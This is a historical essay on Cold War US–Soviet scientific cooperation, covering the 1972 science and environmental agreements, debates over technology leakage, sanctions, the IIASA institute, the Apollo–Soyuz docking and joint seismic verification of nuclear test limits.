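GAO reviewed documents and interviewed officials when the programme was barely eighteen months old, which is one reason it found many meetings but little research. American coordinators who knew something of Soviet work in their field expected four projects to benefit both sides, two to favour the Soviets while giving the Americans something, and two to favour the Soviets heavily. Several other coordinators could not judge because they did not know what the Soviets could do. GAO concluded that the exchange of know-how might favour the Soviets and that political considerations might justify this.

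The agreement was due to expire on 24 May 1977. On 28 March, Press asked the National Academy of Sciences, the leading American association of scientists, to help assess the agreement's benefits and to suggest what form a renewal should take. The Academy responded with the National Research Council's *Review of the US/USSR Agreement on Cooperation* (1977). The request came only eight weeks before the expiry date, which left very little time to gather new evidence, and it presupposed a renewal. The governments extended the agreement for another five years.

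The fullest assessment of the agreement, Ailes and Pardee's *Cooperation in Science and Technology* (1986), appeared after it had ended and compared the working groups by their activities, participants, funding and publications. Counting publications is better than counting meetings, but it cannot show whether the same scientists would have published as much at home. In *Science, Technology and Superpowers*, a review of the book, Carey wrote that a few of the eleven groups started fast and got respectable results, several had little to show, and some late starters had barely begun when the agreement ended. He blamed political relations more than the scientists, since a programme started at a summit depends on the next summit going well.

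The agreements' political value is harder to measure, and assessments of it are modest. According to the National Academies' *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the agreements turned the idea of détente into highly visible activities, but only for a few years. In a 1976 letter about the related agreement on ocean research, printed by the Congressional Research Service (1977), a marine specialist at the University of Washington called such agreements an inevitable consequence of détente. He thought scientists would have found ways to cooperate anyway, and that the agreement allowed governments to take political credit for it. But ocean research had a long tradition of shared voyages, and private cooperation was less likely in some other fields. Americans could hardly have arranged privately to test a generator channel outside Moscow, for example.

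### The environmental agreement

The environmental agreement covered eleven areas, including air and water pollution, nature reserves, city planning, climate, earthquake prediction and environmental law. A joint committee met once a year, and by November 1973 its 17 working groups had held at least 24 meetings and listed 109 topics of common interest. Participating American agencies had spent about $500,000, again from their general budgets.

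The environmental agreement had early problems much like those of the science agreement. The American wildlife service had no Soviet counterpart. The wildlife and permafrost groups could not agree on which of them should study polar bears. In a discussion of solid waste, the Soviets wanted to talk about composting, which the Americans had found uneconomical because less of their rubbish was organic. American expectations were low. Six of the chairmen thought the exchange of technology would favour the Soviets, while five expected both sides to benefit, and officials did not expect large returns for at least five years. Some suggested that the United States was really after rapport. The State Department objected to this gloomy picture, saying that Soviet experience would help in almost every area.

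By mid-1974 American technicians were in the Soviet Union comparing their instruments for measuring air pollution and predicting earthquakes with Soviet ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had high hopes for a Soviet technique that seemed to predict earthquakes. Later American tests did not confirm that it worked, which was disappointing but useful to know. By 1978 there were more than 40 projects, according to *The Citizens' Role in Nature Protection in the U.S.S.R*, an account of a visit that year by American environmental lawyers and campaigners to study Soviet conservation movements.

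In November 1976 the two governments also signed a convention to protect migratory birds and their habitats. This was a binding commitment in a field where their scientists had been working together. Neither the computing nor the microbiology group had led to one. The convention was also easy to agree on, because birds that breed in Siberia and Alaska cross the border whatever governments do, and protecting them required neither side to give up anything it valued much.

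The effect of the cooperation on ozone policy is harder to judge. Waxmonsky (1988), in *U.S.-USSR Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, reports that specialists from the two countries discussed the science of ozone depletion in Moscow just before international talks on limiting the chemicals responsible. He believed that this had helped each country understand the other's position and would make agreement easier. Both countries soon joined the Montreal Protocol, which set the limits. The joint work probably helped a little, but Waxmonsky managed the American side of the environmental programme and had reason to think well of it, and the protocol was the work of many governments, with strong scientific evidence from elsewhere.

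### Whether the exchanges leaked technology

By the early 1980s many people in Washington believed that the Soviet Union had used détente to take American technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) cites CIA disclosures that Soviet and East European intelligence services had been successful enough to threaten American security. Computers were first on the list of their expected next targets.

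Critics thought scientific exchanges gave the Soviet Union militarily useful knowledge. *US-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* (1986), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives three examples. Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute that trained weapons specialists, spent 1976–77 at the University of Michigan studying fuel-air explosives, which ignite a cloud of fuel to produce a blast. His professor advised the US Navy on such weapons, and Gubin kept working on them after he returned home. Another Soviet visitor to Michigan studied craft that fly just above water, which had long interested the Soviet military. A psychologist from Estonia went to Vanderbilt University to study how people interact with machines, and attended a demonstration of Pentagon-funded work.

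Heritage argues more broadly that the two countries were exchanging different things. The Soviets sent engineers and scientists, while the typical American on a long visit was a graduate student or junior lecturer in Russian history or literature. The Soviet scientists could have read American journals at home, but people usually pick up know-how by working beside someone who has it. Soviet theory was strong, but Soviet industry lacked the skill to turn it into reliable products. American project coordinators had told GAO much the same a decade earlier.

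These points are serious, and the Gubin case is alarming, but Heritage does not tie any of the three men to the 1972 science agreement, and its tally of Soviet institutes comes from an academic exchange that began years earlier. Heritage also traces people rather than know-how. Gubin worked on fuel-air weapons after his return, but he came from an institute that trained weapons scientists, and Heritage does not identify anything in a Soviet weapon that came from Michigan. Its broader claim that exchanges yielded information on missile materials, sonar and lasers rests on a US government report that apparently drew on French intelligence. If that report was right, exchanges did leak information, but the importance of those leaks would still depend on their size relative to everything else the Soviets obtained.

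The National Academy of Sciences took up that question in 1982. Its panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, included people with defence and intelligence experience and heard classified briefings. The Corson report accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of militarily useful technology, but found that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. Most had come through espionage, legal and illegal purchases, and companies in third countries.

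The panel proposed that the government restrict university research only where a technology met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with a short step from science to use. It had to have a direct military application, or involve production methods with both civilian and military uses. Its transfer had to be likely to give the Soviet Union a significant military gain in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, or any other sources had to be friendly countries with controls as strict as its own. An appendix by the National Academies describes an earlier and broader attempt to regulate the flow of information, a short-lived office that the Eisenhower administration set up in 1954 without authority from Congress. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in a directive that fundamental research should stay unrestricted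 as far as possible.

Corson and Heritage can both be right. Scientific exchanges may have supplied only a small share of the technology that reached the Soviets and still have passed on something important, and a few hundred visitors were bound to include some with a military purpose. The National Academy had an interest in keeping science open, and Heritage had one in a harder line on Moscow. But the known facts about the 1972 agreement favour Corson, because the Soviets had easier ways to get what they wanted.

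In the water resources group, Soviet officials asked to see the Grand Coulee Dam, the largest in the United States. The American government refused because the Soviets had three times kept Americans away from a comparable dam. The Soviets then approached an American company whose equipment was installed at Grand Coulee, and it gave them a two-day tour and some technical information. The American government had tried to get something in return for access, and the tour removed its only leverage for getting into the Soviet dam.

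Trade was also much larger than scientific cooperation. By the end of 1973, more than 40 American companies had signed or were negotiating cooperation agreements with Moscow, and the US Export-Import Bank helped to finance a $342 million sale of equipment for a truck and engine factory. American officials later reported that trucks from that factory had carried Soviet soldiers into Afghanistan. Nobody has traced any comparable military use back to the joint working groups.

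### Science as a sanction

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. A month later the Soviet government banished Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, to the closed city of Gorky. On 31 January 1980 Press and State Department officials explained to Congress how they had responded. The record of that hearing, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (U.S. Congress, 1980), shows how a government can use joint science to punish a rival.

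Press said they had decided to restrict activities but keep the framework in place, and they had not cancelled any agreement. On 7 January the United States had called off three high-level meetings, on agriculture, housing and health, and told the Moscow institute that it would not ship the American-built generator channel on 20 January as planned. From then on the State Department reviewed every event in advance and approved only low-level exchanges that were of particular scientific interest to the United States or served a humanitarian purpose.

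The State Department deliberately kept a small number of exchanges going so that the arrangements would still be in place when relations improved and American researchers would have a reason to stay with their projects. A Soviet delegation on science policy could not come to the United States because a deputy minister was to lead it, and an American group dropped a trip to discuss coal mining because it promised too little benefit. But Soviet experts on fire-resistant buildings and biological pest control were welcome, and six American cancer researchers were still going to the Soviet Union.

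Scientists added sanctions of their own. The National Academy suspended its exchanges in protest at Sakharov's treatment, and the Federation of American Scientists invited its members to pledge to boycott official exchanges until he was free. Unlike the government's sanctions, these were a protest against how Moscow treated scientists, but Soviet scientists who sympathised with Sakharov lost their contacts too.

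Press also told Congress that Soviet methods of treating waste water, gained through the joint work, would have cost $55 million to develop in the United States, and that information on nuclear fusion had saved about $10 million and up to two years of experiments. The figures covered several agreements, and Press, who had overseen the programme, had to guess what the country would otherwise have spent. But he was announcing cuts at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what would be lost. He added that Soviet participation had been improving. Younger and abler scientists had begun to come, including Jewish scholars whom Moscow had often kept at home, and the Americans had made progress by dropping projects on which the Soviets did not deliver.

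Neither side had much at stake in the agreements, which had made them easy to sign and now made the sanctions appealing to Washington. The sanctions did not visibly affect Soviet policy, and Soviet forces stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. The effects of the science sanctions cannot be separated from those of the grain embargo and the Olympic boycott of the same year, but if those measures did not move the Soviet leaders, cancelling meetings on subjects such as housing was unlikely to.

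This is also evidence against Nixon's original argument. After eight years of joint work, the Soviet Union had some interest in continuing it, but far too little to outweigh what its leaders thought was at stake for them in Afghanistan. Press himself called the programme "rather modest". A much larger one might have restrained Soviet leaders more, but it would have required the United States to depend on Soviet goodwill, which no American government wanted.

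Reagan went further after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, announcing that the United States would not renew the science agreements that were about to expire. According to a White House file at the Reagan Library, the agreements on science and technology, energy and space lapsed in 1982. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the United States also suspended an extension of the transport agreement. The agriculture agreement was still in force but idle, because the ban on high-level contacts continued. The agreements on the environment, health and artificial hearts remained active.

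### Why the environmental agreement survived

Subject matter is the most obvious explanation for why some agreements survived, but it cannot be the only one. Pollution and disease harm people in both countries, and hardly anyone feared that the Soviets would put a study of urban parks to military use. The surviving agreements fit this pattern, as do the exceptions that the State Department made in 1980. But the science and technology agreement covered forestry and water resources, which were just as harmless, and that work lapsed with the rest of the agreement. Reagan's decision applied to whole agreements, not to individual topics within them.

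The science and technology agreement ended after each five-year term unless both governments chose to extend it. But the environmental agreement, whose text the EPA published as *U.S. and U.S.S.R. Sign Environmental Cooperation Treaty* (1972), renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave notice at least six months before a period ended.

The second of those periods was due to end on 23 May 1982, so the last day for giving notice was 23 November 1981. When Reagan looked for ways to punish Moscow after martial law began in Poland on 13 December, he could simply let the science and technology agreement expire, but the deadline for ending the environmental agreement on its own terms had passed, and the next chance would not come until late 1986. Nobody seems to have planned this timing. He could still have frozen the environmental work, as he did with agriculture, so the notice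 clause explains why the agreement remained in force but not why people kept using it.

Money explains very little of why the two agreements fared differently. Both programmes were cheap, agencies funded them from their general budgets, and almost all of the American spending took place in the United States. Visibility is a more likely explanation. An agreement with "technology" in its title was awkward to renew when the newspapers were full of reports of stolen technology, and Reagan named science and technology when he announced his sanctions. The environmental agreement had come out of the same summit, but by 1981 it was mainly of interest to specialists.

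Those specialists probably account for much of what happened after 1982. Many agencies shared the science and technology agreement, but it wasn't central to any of them, whereas the EPA had a small staff for the environmental programme and a manager who worked only on it. A contributor to the Foreign Service Journal (1978) had predicted as much, arguing that technical people's relationships endure because they stay for the length of their careers, while politicians keep leaving.

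Waxmonsky counted about 2,200 American and Soviet specialists exchanged in roughly eight years, during the worst period in relations since the early 1960s. Senior officials stopped meeting for several years after the invasion of Afghanistan, but water-quality modellers and seismologists carried on. Waxmonsky credited a few committed people and joked that they had succeeded despite bureaucrats like himself. He was not a neutral judge, and a count of visitors does not measure what they achieved. Still, the exchange shows that such work can continue when politicians are not talking, as long as they do not stop it.

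Even then, the expansion of scientific cooperation mostly followed politics. According to the National Academies' *Perestroika and Expansion of Scientific Cooperation*, the National Academy decided to rebuild a broad programme with its Soviet counterpart in 1985, when relations between the two governments were generally warming. The Academy also wanted a better channel for raising human rights, a reason for cooperation that Nixon had not mentioned.

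### A shared institute near Vienna

In October 1972, five months after the summit, scientific bodies from twelve countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which some people now suggest as a model for an AI institute. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, and Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official, had led about five years of negotiations. Austria offered a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, outside Vienna. The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa became the first director, and Gvishiani chaired the council.

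IIASA differed from the bilateral agreements in almost every practical respect. Its members were academies and similar organisations, usually funded by governments, and the American and Soviet members paid equal shares. Researchers from both blocs worked in the same building for months or years, so they could talk without arranging a visit each time. They built mathematical models to compare the effects of different policies on problems such as energy supply, water and air pollution. Such modelling needs data and computers but few industrial secrets.

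In the early 1980s the Reagan administration withdrew the American government's contribution to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, at a time of budget cuts and suspicion that the institute gave Soviet analysts access to Western methods and computing. The National Academy of Sciences gave up its membership at the end of 1982, and Britain's Royal Society left too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a separate learned society, then took over the American seat with private money. Because the institute had many other member countries, it survived the loss of American government support, which would have closed a bilateral programme.

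In the following years IIASA's researchers built a model of acid rain, which is caused largely by sulphur from power stations and often falls outside the country that produced it. The model estimated where each country's emissions would land, how much damage they would do and what it would cost to reduce them. Eastern and Western European governments used it to negotiate a new agreement on sulphur emissions, which they signed in 1994. The Cold War was over by then, which made the politics much easier, but Eastern and Western scientists had developed the model together, so neither side had to accept the other's figures on trust.

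## The Apollo–Soyuz joint space flight

Most of the joint work agreed in Moscow in 1972 had no deadline, but the space agreement committed the two countries to docking an American and a Soviet spacecraft in 1975. On 17 July 1975 an Apollo craft with three astronauts docked with a Soyuz craft with two cosmonauts, 225 kilometres above the Earth. Over the next two days the crews visited each other and carried out five joint experiments.

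The Soviet Union rejected or ignored most American proposals for joint work in space during the 1960s, according to *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1970 the Soviet Union accepted one, for a common docking system that would let each country rescue the other's crews. Some observers thought Moscow wanted technical help after several failed Soviet dockings, while others thought it wanted a better image. When the two space agencies drew up a wider plan in January 1971, Soviet officials preferred general wording, but NASA insisted on specific goals because a vaguer agreement in the 1960s had achieved little.

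### Two spacecraft that did not fit together

The United States and the Soviet Union each docked its own spacecraft by pushing a probe on one into a cone on the other. A craft with a probe could join only a craft with a matching cone, so engineers had to plan each pair in advance. This design was little use for a rescue, and American and Soviet probes and cones did not match each other.

The joint teams replaced the probe and cone with a mechanism that was the same on both sides. Each half had a ring with three petal-shaped guide plates. One craft extended its ring while the other kept its ring retracted. As they met, the plates slid between each other and aligned the rings, and latches held them together. The extended ring then retracted, pulling the two craft together until hooks locked them and seals made the joint airtight. Either half could take the active role. Apollo did so at the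 first docking, and Soyuz did so at the second, two days later.

The difference in cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed almost pure oxygen at a pressure of 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of the pressure at sea level. Soyuz carried ordinary air at 760 millimetres. Anyone who moved quickly from Soyuz to Apollo risked the bends, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles as the pressure falls. They would first have to breathe pure oxygen for a long time to clear the nitrogen from their body.

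Neither spacecraft could simply switch to the other's cabin atmosphere. *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, explains that Apollo's structure could not hold a pressure above 414 millimetres of mercury. Lowering the pressure in Soyuz increased the danger of fire. People need about as much oxygen as they get at sea level, where it makes up 21% of the air, or about 160 of the 760 millimetres. If the total pressure falls, oxygen must make up a larger share of the air, and things burn more easily. The Soviets limited that share to 40%.

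| Soyuz cabin | Total pressure (mm of mercury) | Oxygen share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 760 | 21% |
| As lowered for the joint flight | about 530 | 30% |
| At the limit of Apollo's structure | 414 | 39% |
| At Apollo's normal pressure | 258 | 62% |

A shared pressure of 414 millimetres would only just have met both limits and would have required rebuilding much of both craft. Instead the Americans built a docking module to serve as an airlock. It was a cylinder about three metres long and one and a half metres wide. One end fitted Apollo's existing probe, and the other had the new mechanism. Two people could enter, close the hatch behind them and wait while the pressure changed. The Soviets also agreed to lower the pressure in Soyuz while the craft were docked, which removed the need to breathe pure oxygen for long periods. *The Partnership* calls this an important concession.

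### Working to a shared interface

Each country built its own half of the docking mechanism to shared specifications. These fixed the shape, size and behaviour of the parts that had to meet, but not the machinery behind them. For example, the American half absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulic cylinders, while the Soviet half used gears and brakes. Engineers tested the two halves together in Houston in late 1973. According to NASA, apart from the new docking module, both craft flew with only minor changes from earlier missions.

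This arrangement limited how much technology either side had to reveal. It also kept the work on schedule, because neither country could reach the goal alone. GAO found in 1975 that Apollo–Soyuz had a clear goal, mutual dependence, settled rules for communication and enough money, which most of the other joint projects lacked. Both sides approved agendas and minutes in writing, and their engineers solved many problems in regular telephone calls.

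The State Department replied that such dependence was unusual, if not unique. The National Science Foundation said that spaceflight was a poor comparison because each government ran its whole programme from a few sites, whereas the science and technology agreement involved many universities and institutes. Both objections had merit. Docking also suits this method because engineers can specify exactly where two machines must meet and then test whether they fit, but few research projects can be divided so clearly.

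### What each side had to disclose

Astronauts visiting Soyuz would depend on parts of the spacecraft that the docking specifications didn't cover. In June 1971, the three cosmonauts of Soyuz 11 had died when their cabin lost pressure on the way home. Glynn Lunney, the American technical director, asked his Soviet counterpart, Konstantin Bushuyev, for the cause in March 1973, and the Americans asked again in June and July. *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978) describes Bushuyev as seeming to stall, saying that the Soviets should get copies of the Apollo failure reports in return. Lunney showed him a message in which the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences acknowledged receiving the report on Apollo 13, the Moon mission that had nearly killed its crew. Bushuyev then promised to work on the request, but would not put the promise in the minutes.

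He gave a full account in Moscow that October. Twelve explosive charges were meant to fire in sequence to separate two parts of the craft, but they had fired all at once. The shock opened a valve 168 kilometres up, and the loss of air killed the crew within about 30 seconds. Investigators had found traces of explosive powder in the valve, and flight records showed the craft's thrusters firing to counteract the escaping air. Soviet engineers had since changed the design and tested it on two uncrewed flights and one crewed flight.

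American specialists could check this explanation against the flight data, and it fitted. They had already concluded that the fault posed no real danger while the two craft were docked, so the Soviets had disclosed more than the American crew's safety required. According to *The Partnership*, people at the meeting believed that Bushuyev had had to persuade many officials at home. The disclosure is better evidence of trust than the signing of the agreement because admitting fatal mistakes was embarrassing, unlike holding a summit.

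The openness did not extend to the rest of the Soviet programme. At the same meeting George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, asked about two craft launched that spring. American tracking stations had seen one of them, the space station Salyut 2, apparently break up. Boris Petrov, the senior Soviet official there, replied that Salyut 2 was never meant to carry a crew and that the other craft, Cosmos 557, had nothing to do with crewed flight. Both answers were false. Salyut 2 was a military station meant for cosmonauts, and Cosmos 557 was a civilian station that had failed soon after launch.

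Information about the air supply was easier to get. American engineers learned that Soyuz had never carried bottles of compressed gas, so it had no reserve to refill a leaking cabin. NASA suggested adding an emergency supply, and the Soviets agreed. The Soviets were slower with paperwork. At one meeting in June 1973, they produced a report 13 months late and expected the Americans to sign it on the spot, but the Americans refused. Bushuyev often had to consult his superiors before he could answer a question, even in Moscow.

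The two sides also opened sites to each other. American journalists toured Star City, the cosmonauts' training centre near Moscow, in June 1973. Low and his colleagues visited Star City and the mission control centre at Kaliningrad that October. Crews trained in each other's countries for two to three weeks at a time. Cosmonauts visited the Florida launch site in February 1975, and *The Partnership* records that the American crews toured Baikonur, the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan, that April. Low returned in May to inspect the Soviet spacecraft. During the flight, 15 Soviet specialists and interpreters were at mission control in Houston.

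This openness was a much larger change for the Soviet Union than for the United States, which already let reporters watch its launches. Mission control was especially awkward for the Kremlin, according to RussianSpaceWeb's online history, *Apollo-Soyuz project, ASTP*. Soviet controllers had run earlier crewed flights from a military site in Crimea, so Moscow let foreigners see the centre at Kaliningrad instead. It also announced the joint flight in advance, which it had not done for any earlier space project, and began to do the same for some other Soyuz launches.

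### What the flight cost and what it bought

NASA expected to spend $250 million on the project. The largest items were changes to the Apollo craft ($55.8 million), launch operations ($53.9 million) and the docking module ($49.9 million). Experiments accounted for only $13 million. The estimate excluded an Apollo craft and a Saturn rocket left over from the Moon programme, together worth about $100 million. NASA later put the project's direct cost at $214.2 million, which was still more than 400 times what American agencies had spent on the environmental agreement in its first 16 months. The space agreement was expensive, but it did not restrict what either country could build.

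Nobody outside the Soviet government knew what the Soviets spent on the mission. NASA argued that their promise to prepare a second Soyuz as a backup balanced the cost of the docking module. GAO objected that the Soviets could use the backup on a later mission of their own, which they did in September 1976.

GAO also doubted the main practical benefit, space rescue. Apollo had only five 16-minute launch opportunities over five days to reach a Soyuz already in orbit. The Soviets would need about ten days to prepare a second launch, probably too long for a crew running out of air. NASA's next spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, would not normally carry a docking module, and NASA expected to rescue one shuttle with another. The new docking mechanism made a rescue physically possible, but neither country had a rescue service.

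NASA also expected the flight to provide experience of working across languages and procedures, and to keep its teams together until the Shuttle was ready. The project employed about 4,400 people at its peak. Keeping the teams together was a good reason for NASA to want the flight, but any funded mission would have done that.

Depending on a rival also carried a financial risk. In October 1973 members of Congress asked what would happen if the Soviets never turned up, since the mission then included only $10 million of experiments. Low answered that NASA might cancel if the Soviets withdrew early, but would probably want to fly if Apollo was already on the launch pad. Representative John Wydler saw dangers in announcing such a plan, because he thought that if Moscow did the same, Americans would conclude that it did not expect the United States to fly.

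### The objections at the time

Critics called the flight a "costly space circus" and a "250 million dollar handshake". They also feared that the Soviet Union would acquire American technology and appear technically equal to the United States. Some observers thought the Soviet Union had learned useful things about command and control, and about how Americans manage large projects.

Christopher Kraft, who directed NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston, replied in a foreword to Ezell and Ezell's history that public journals had already described NASA's systems. He wrote that nobody could build an Apollo by reading about it or visiting a factory, because building one had taken experienced people years of small steps. Kraft was defending his own project, and his point about experience is weaker than his point about publication, since working alongside experienced people is one way to acquire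 their skill. But only about a hundred Americans and no more than two hundred Soviets ever dealt with each other directly. A 1980 congressional study, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, found no evidence that technology transferred in the joint space work had harmed either side. Improvements in Soviet management would be hard to trace, so the study does not rule out a modest Soviet gain.

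Other critics worried about the crew's safety. According to *The Partnership*, *Aviation Week* reported in 1974, drawing on conversations with astronauts, that Soyuz was in some respects less capable than Mercury, the first American craft to carry a person. In April 1975 a Soyuz rocket failed during launch, and its two cosmonauts survived an emergency landing. Soviet officials replied that the joint flight would use a newer model of rocket. Safety reviewers noted that Soyuz's two crew compartments had passed tests at 1.65 and 1.8 times normal air pressure. The worst danger turned out to be on the American craft, where poisonous fumes from Apollo's thrusters entered the cabin during descent and put the three astronauts in hospital.

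The criticism that the flight was a spectacle is the hardest to answer, because its supporters wanted one. They hoped that live television pictures of former enemies shaking hands would show the world that détente worked. The Soviet press used the same pictures to suggest that the Soviet Union led in space. A government with bad intentions would also have welcomed such publicity, so taking part revealed little about Soviet aims. The flight did not slow military competition in space either, and the Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons in 1976.

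### No second flight

The two governments had not agreed on another joint flight when Apollo and Soyuz landed. They renewed the space agreement in May 1977 and began to study a meeting between the Shuttle and a Soviet Salyut space station. The two craft would have complemented each other, because a Salyut could stay in orbit for long periods and the Shuttle could bring people and heavy supplies. Planners assumed the first flight would take place in 1981.

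By 1978 a quarrel over human rights had damaged relations, and the White House was asking whether the United States should be seen joining Moscow in another expensive mission. It gradually dropped the plan. Reagan let the agreement lapse in 1982 as part of his sanctions over Poland. Apollo–Soyuz had been the most successful part of the cooperation, but its visibility made it politically awkward to repeat.

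Smaller projects lasted longer. NASA continued to receive scans from Soviet scientists showing how cosmonauts lost bone on long flights, which American researchers valued because they had no space station of their own. In 1983 a Soviet satellite carrying monkeys also carried four American medical devices. Three American instruments flew on Soviet probes to Venus and Halley's Comet, under arrangements made through West German and Hungarian partners. The Soviet government did not officially recognise the American role.

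### Shuttle–Mir and the space station

The two governments signed a new space agreement in 1987, as relations improved under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1995 the shuttle Atlantis docked with the Russian space station Mir. It used a version of the 1975 docking mechanism updated by Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the engineer who had led the Soviet work on the original. Thomas Stafford, who had commanded Apollo in 1975, led a group advising NASA on the Mir missions. Shuttles used the same family of mechanisms to dock with the International Space Station until the last shuttle flight in 2011.

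The design and some of the people from Apollo–Soyuz carried over to the later work and probably made it quicker and easier. But not all of that work can be counted as a return on the money spent in 1975, because the Soviets had redesigned the docking mechanism mainly for their own shuttle, Buran, and NASA could have developed another one in a few years.

The politics had changed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) describes joint projects that would have been unimaginable a few years earlier. The US government wanted to support Russia's economy and keep its rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries seeking missiles. NASA planned to buy nearly $650 million of Russian goods and services between 1994 and 1997, well over twice the price of Apollo–Soyuz, not adjusted for inflation.

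In the late 1970s, the docking design was new, the engineers still knew each other and a plan for a second mission existed, yet the two governments could not carry it out. By the early 1990s much of that advantage had gone, but they agreed to something far larger. This suggests that the end of the Cold War was necessary for this larger agreement, and that Apollo–Soyuz only helped.

The space station has since survived quarrels like those that ended the 1972 agreement. Americans and Russians kept flying there together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, largely because neither country could easily run the station without the other. In 1982, by contrast, the United States could abandon the space agreement and lose almost nothing.

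### The Wolf Amendment

The United States has taken the opposite approach with China. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, added a clause to the agency's annual budget. The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites, unless Congress specifically authorises it. Wolf feared that China would steal technology, and he objected to its treatment of dissidents and religious believers. Congress has repeated the clause in later budgets.

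Later versions allow an exception if NASA consults the FBI and certifies in advance that an activity carries no risk of passing on information that matters to national or economic security, and that it will not knowingly involve officials responsible for human rights abuses. NASA has used the exception for small exchanges, such as coordinating observations of a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon in 2019. The restriction does not cover projects with several countries.

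Apollo–Soyuz would have struggled to pass this test. Its design kept the risk of leaks low, but nobody could have certified that there was no risk while Soviet engineers worked in Houston. The American gains, such as access to Baikonur and the account of Soyuz 11, would not have counted. The test also reverses the burden of proof. Nixon could agree to a joint flight and seek the money from Congress afterwards, whereas NASA now has to justify even a modest exchange with China before it begins.

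The amendment has probably prevented some leaks from NASA, though that is hard to measure. It has not stopped China from building a space station, which has had crews on board since 2021. Chinese spacecraft dock there with a mechanism based on later Russian versions of the one used in 1975. According to a Chinese national standard, the mechanism conforms to the international docking standard. The international standard is public, so China could adopt it without an agreement with NASA. Nobody has tested whether an American craft could dock at the station, and a rescue would also require shared radio links and procedures, and crews who had trained together.

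## Joint US–Soviet monitoring of nuclear tests

At a Pugwash conference in 1962, scientists suggested using sealed seismic stations to determine whether distant tremors were nuclear explosions. By the 1980s the two governments were arguing about how large such explosions were. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, and for most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably cheating. American and Soviet scientists worked together on measuring the size of explosions, first under a private agreement and then in an official experiment at both countries' test sites.

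The limit was generous. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Kissinger raised the figure before the Soviets had replied, because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit also took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads first.

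### Why the same tremor can mean different yields

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion, the energy it releases, in two steps. They first measure the waves that reach stations around the world and average the results into a magnitude. Then they convert the magnitude into kilotons, using a formula based on past explosions of known yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

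The Americans had derived their constants, A and B, from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep below both places is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of a passing wave. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less, so the same explosion produces a larger tremor at a distant station. The bias correction is meant to allow for this difference. American scientists had seen the problem in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also absorbs little, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

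The American constants were classified, but illustrative ones show how much the correction matters. If A is 4, B is 0.75, and waves from Kazakhstan arrive 0.35 of a magnitude stronger than waves from Nevada, a legal test of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 5.98. With no correction, the Nevada formula gives a yield of 439 kilotons. With half the necessary correction, it gives 257 kilotons, which still looks like a flagrant violation.

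The US government made an error of this kind. In 1976 the Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit, and the Carter administration privately protested to Moscow, which denied the charge. The next year the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The best available correction still puts a few Soviet tests above the limit, but van der Vink and Paine show that random error would produce about that much scatter even if every test had been legal.

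The dispute was also about this random error. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less under one time in 40, and would be just as likely to be measured at 600 or more, so a government that wanted to cheat could not count on a low estimate.

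Both kinds of error could be reduced. Stations inside the Soviet Union could record types of wave that weaken over long distances, and combining three independent measurements, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. The Soviets could also disclose the yields of some past tests so that the Americans could work out a formula for Semipalatinsk. Under the treaty's original protocol, the Soviets would provide such data only after ratification, but some senators were reluctant to ratify because they doubted the measurements that the data would have improved.

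Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral. Van der Vink worked for a university consortium that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Paine worked for the group behind the private agreement of 1986. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had no such interest, reached much the same view of seismic methods in 1988.

### American seismologists near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration refused. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental group based in New York, then took its own proposal to Moscow, and on 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project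 aimed to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to improve estimates of yields under the existing limit.

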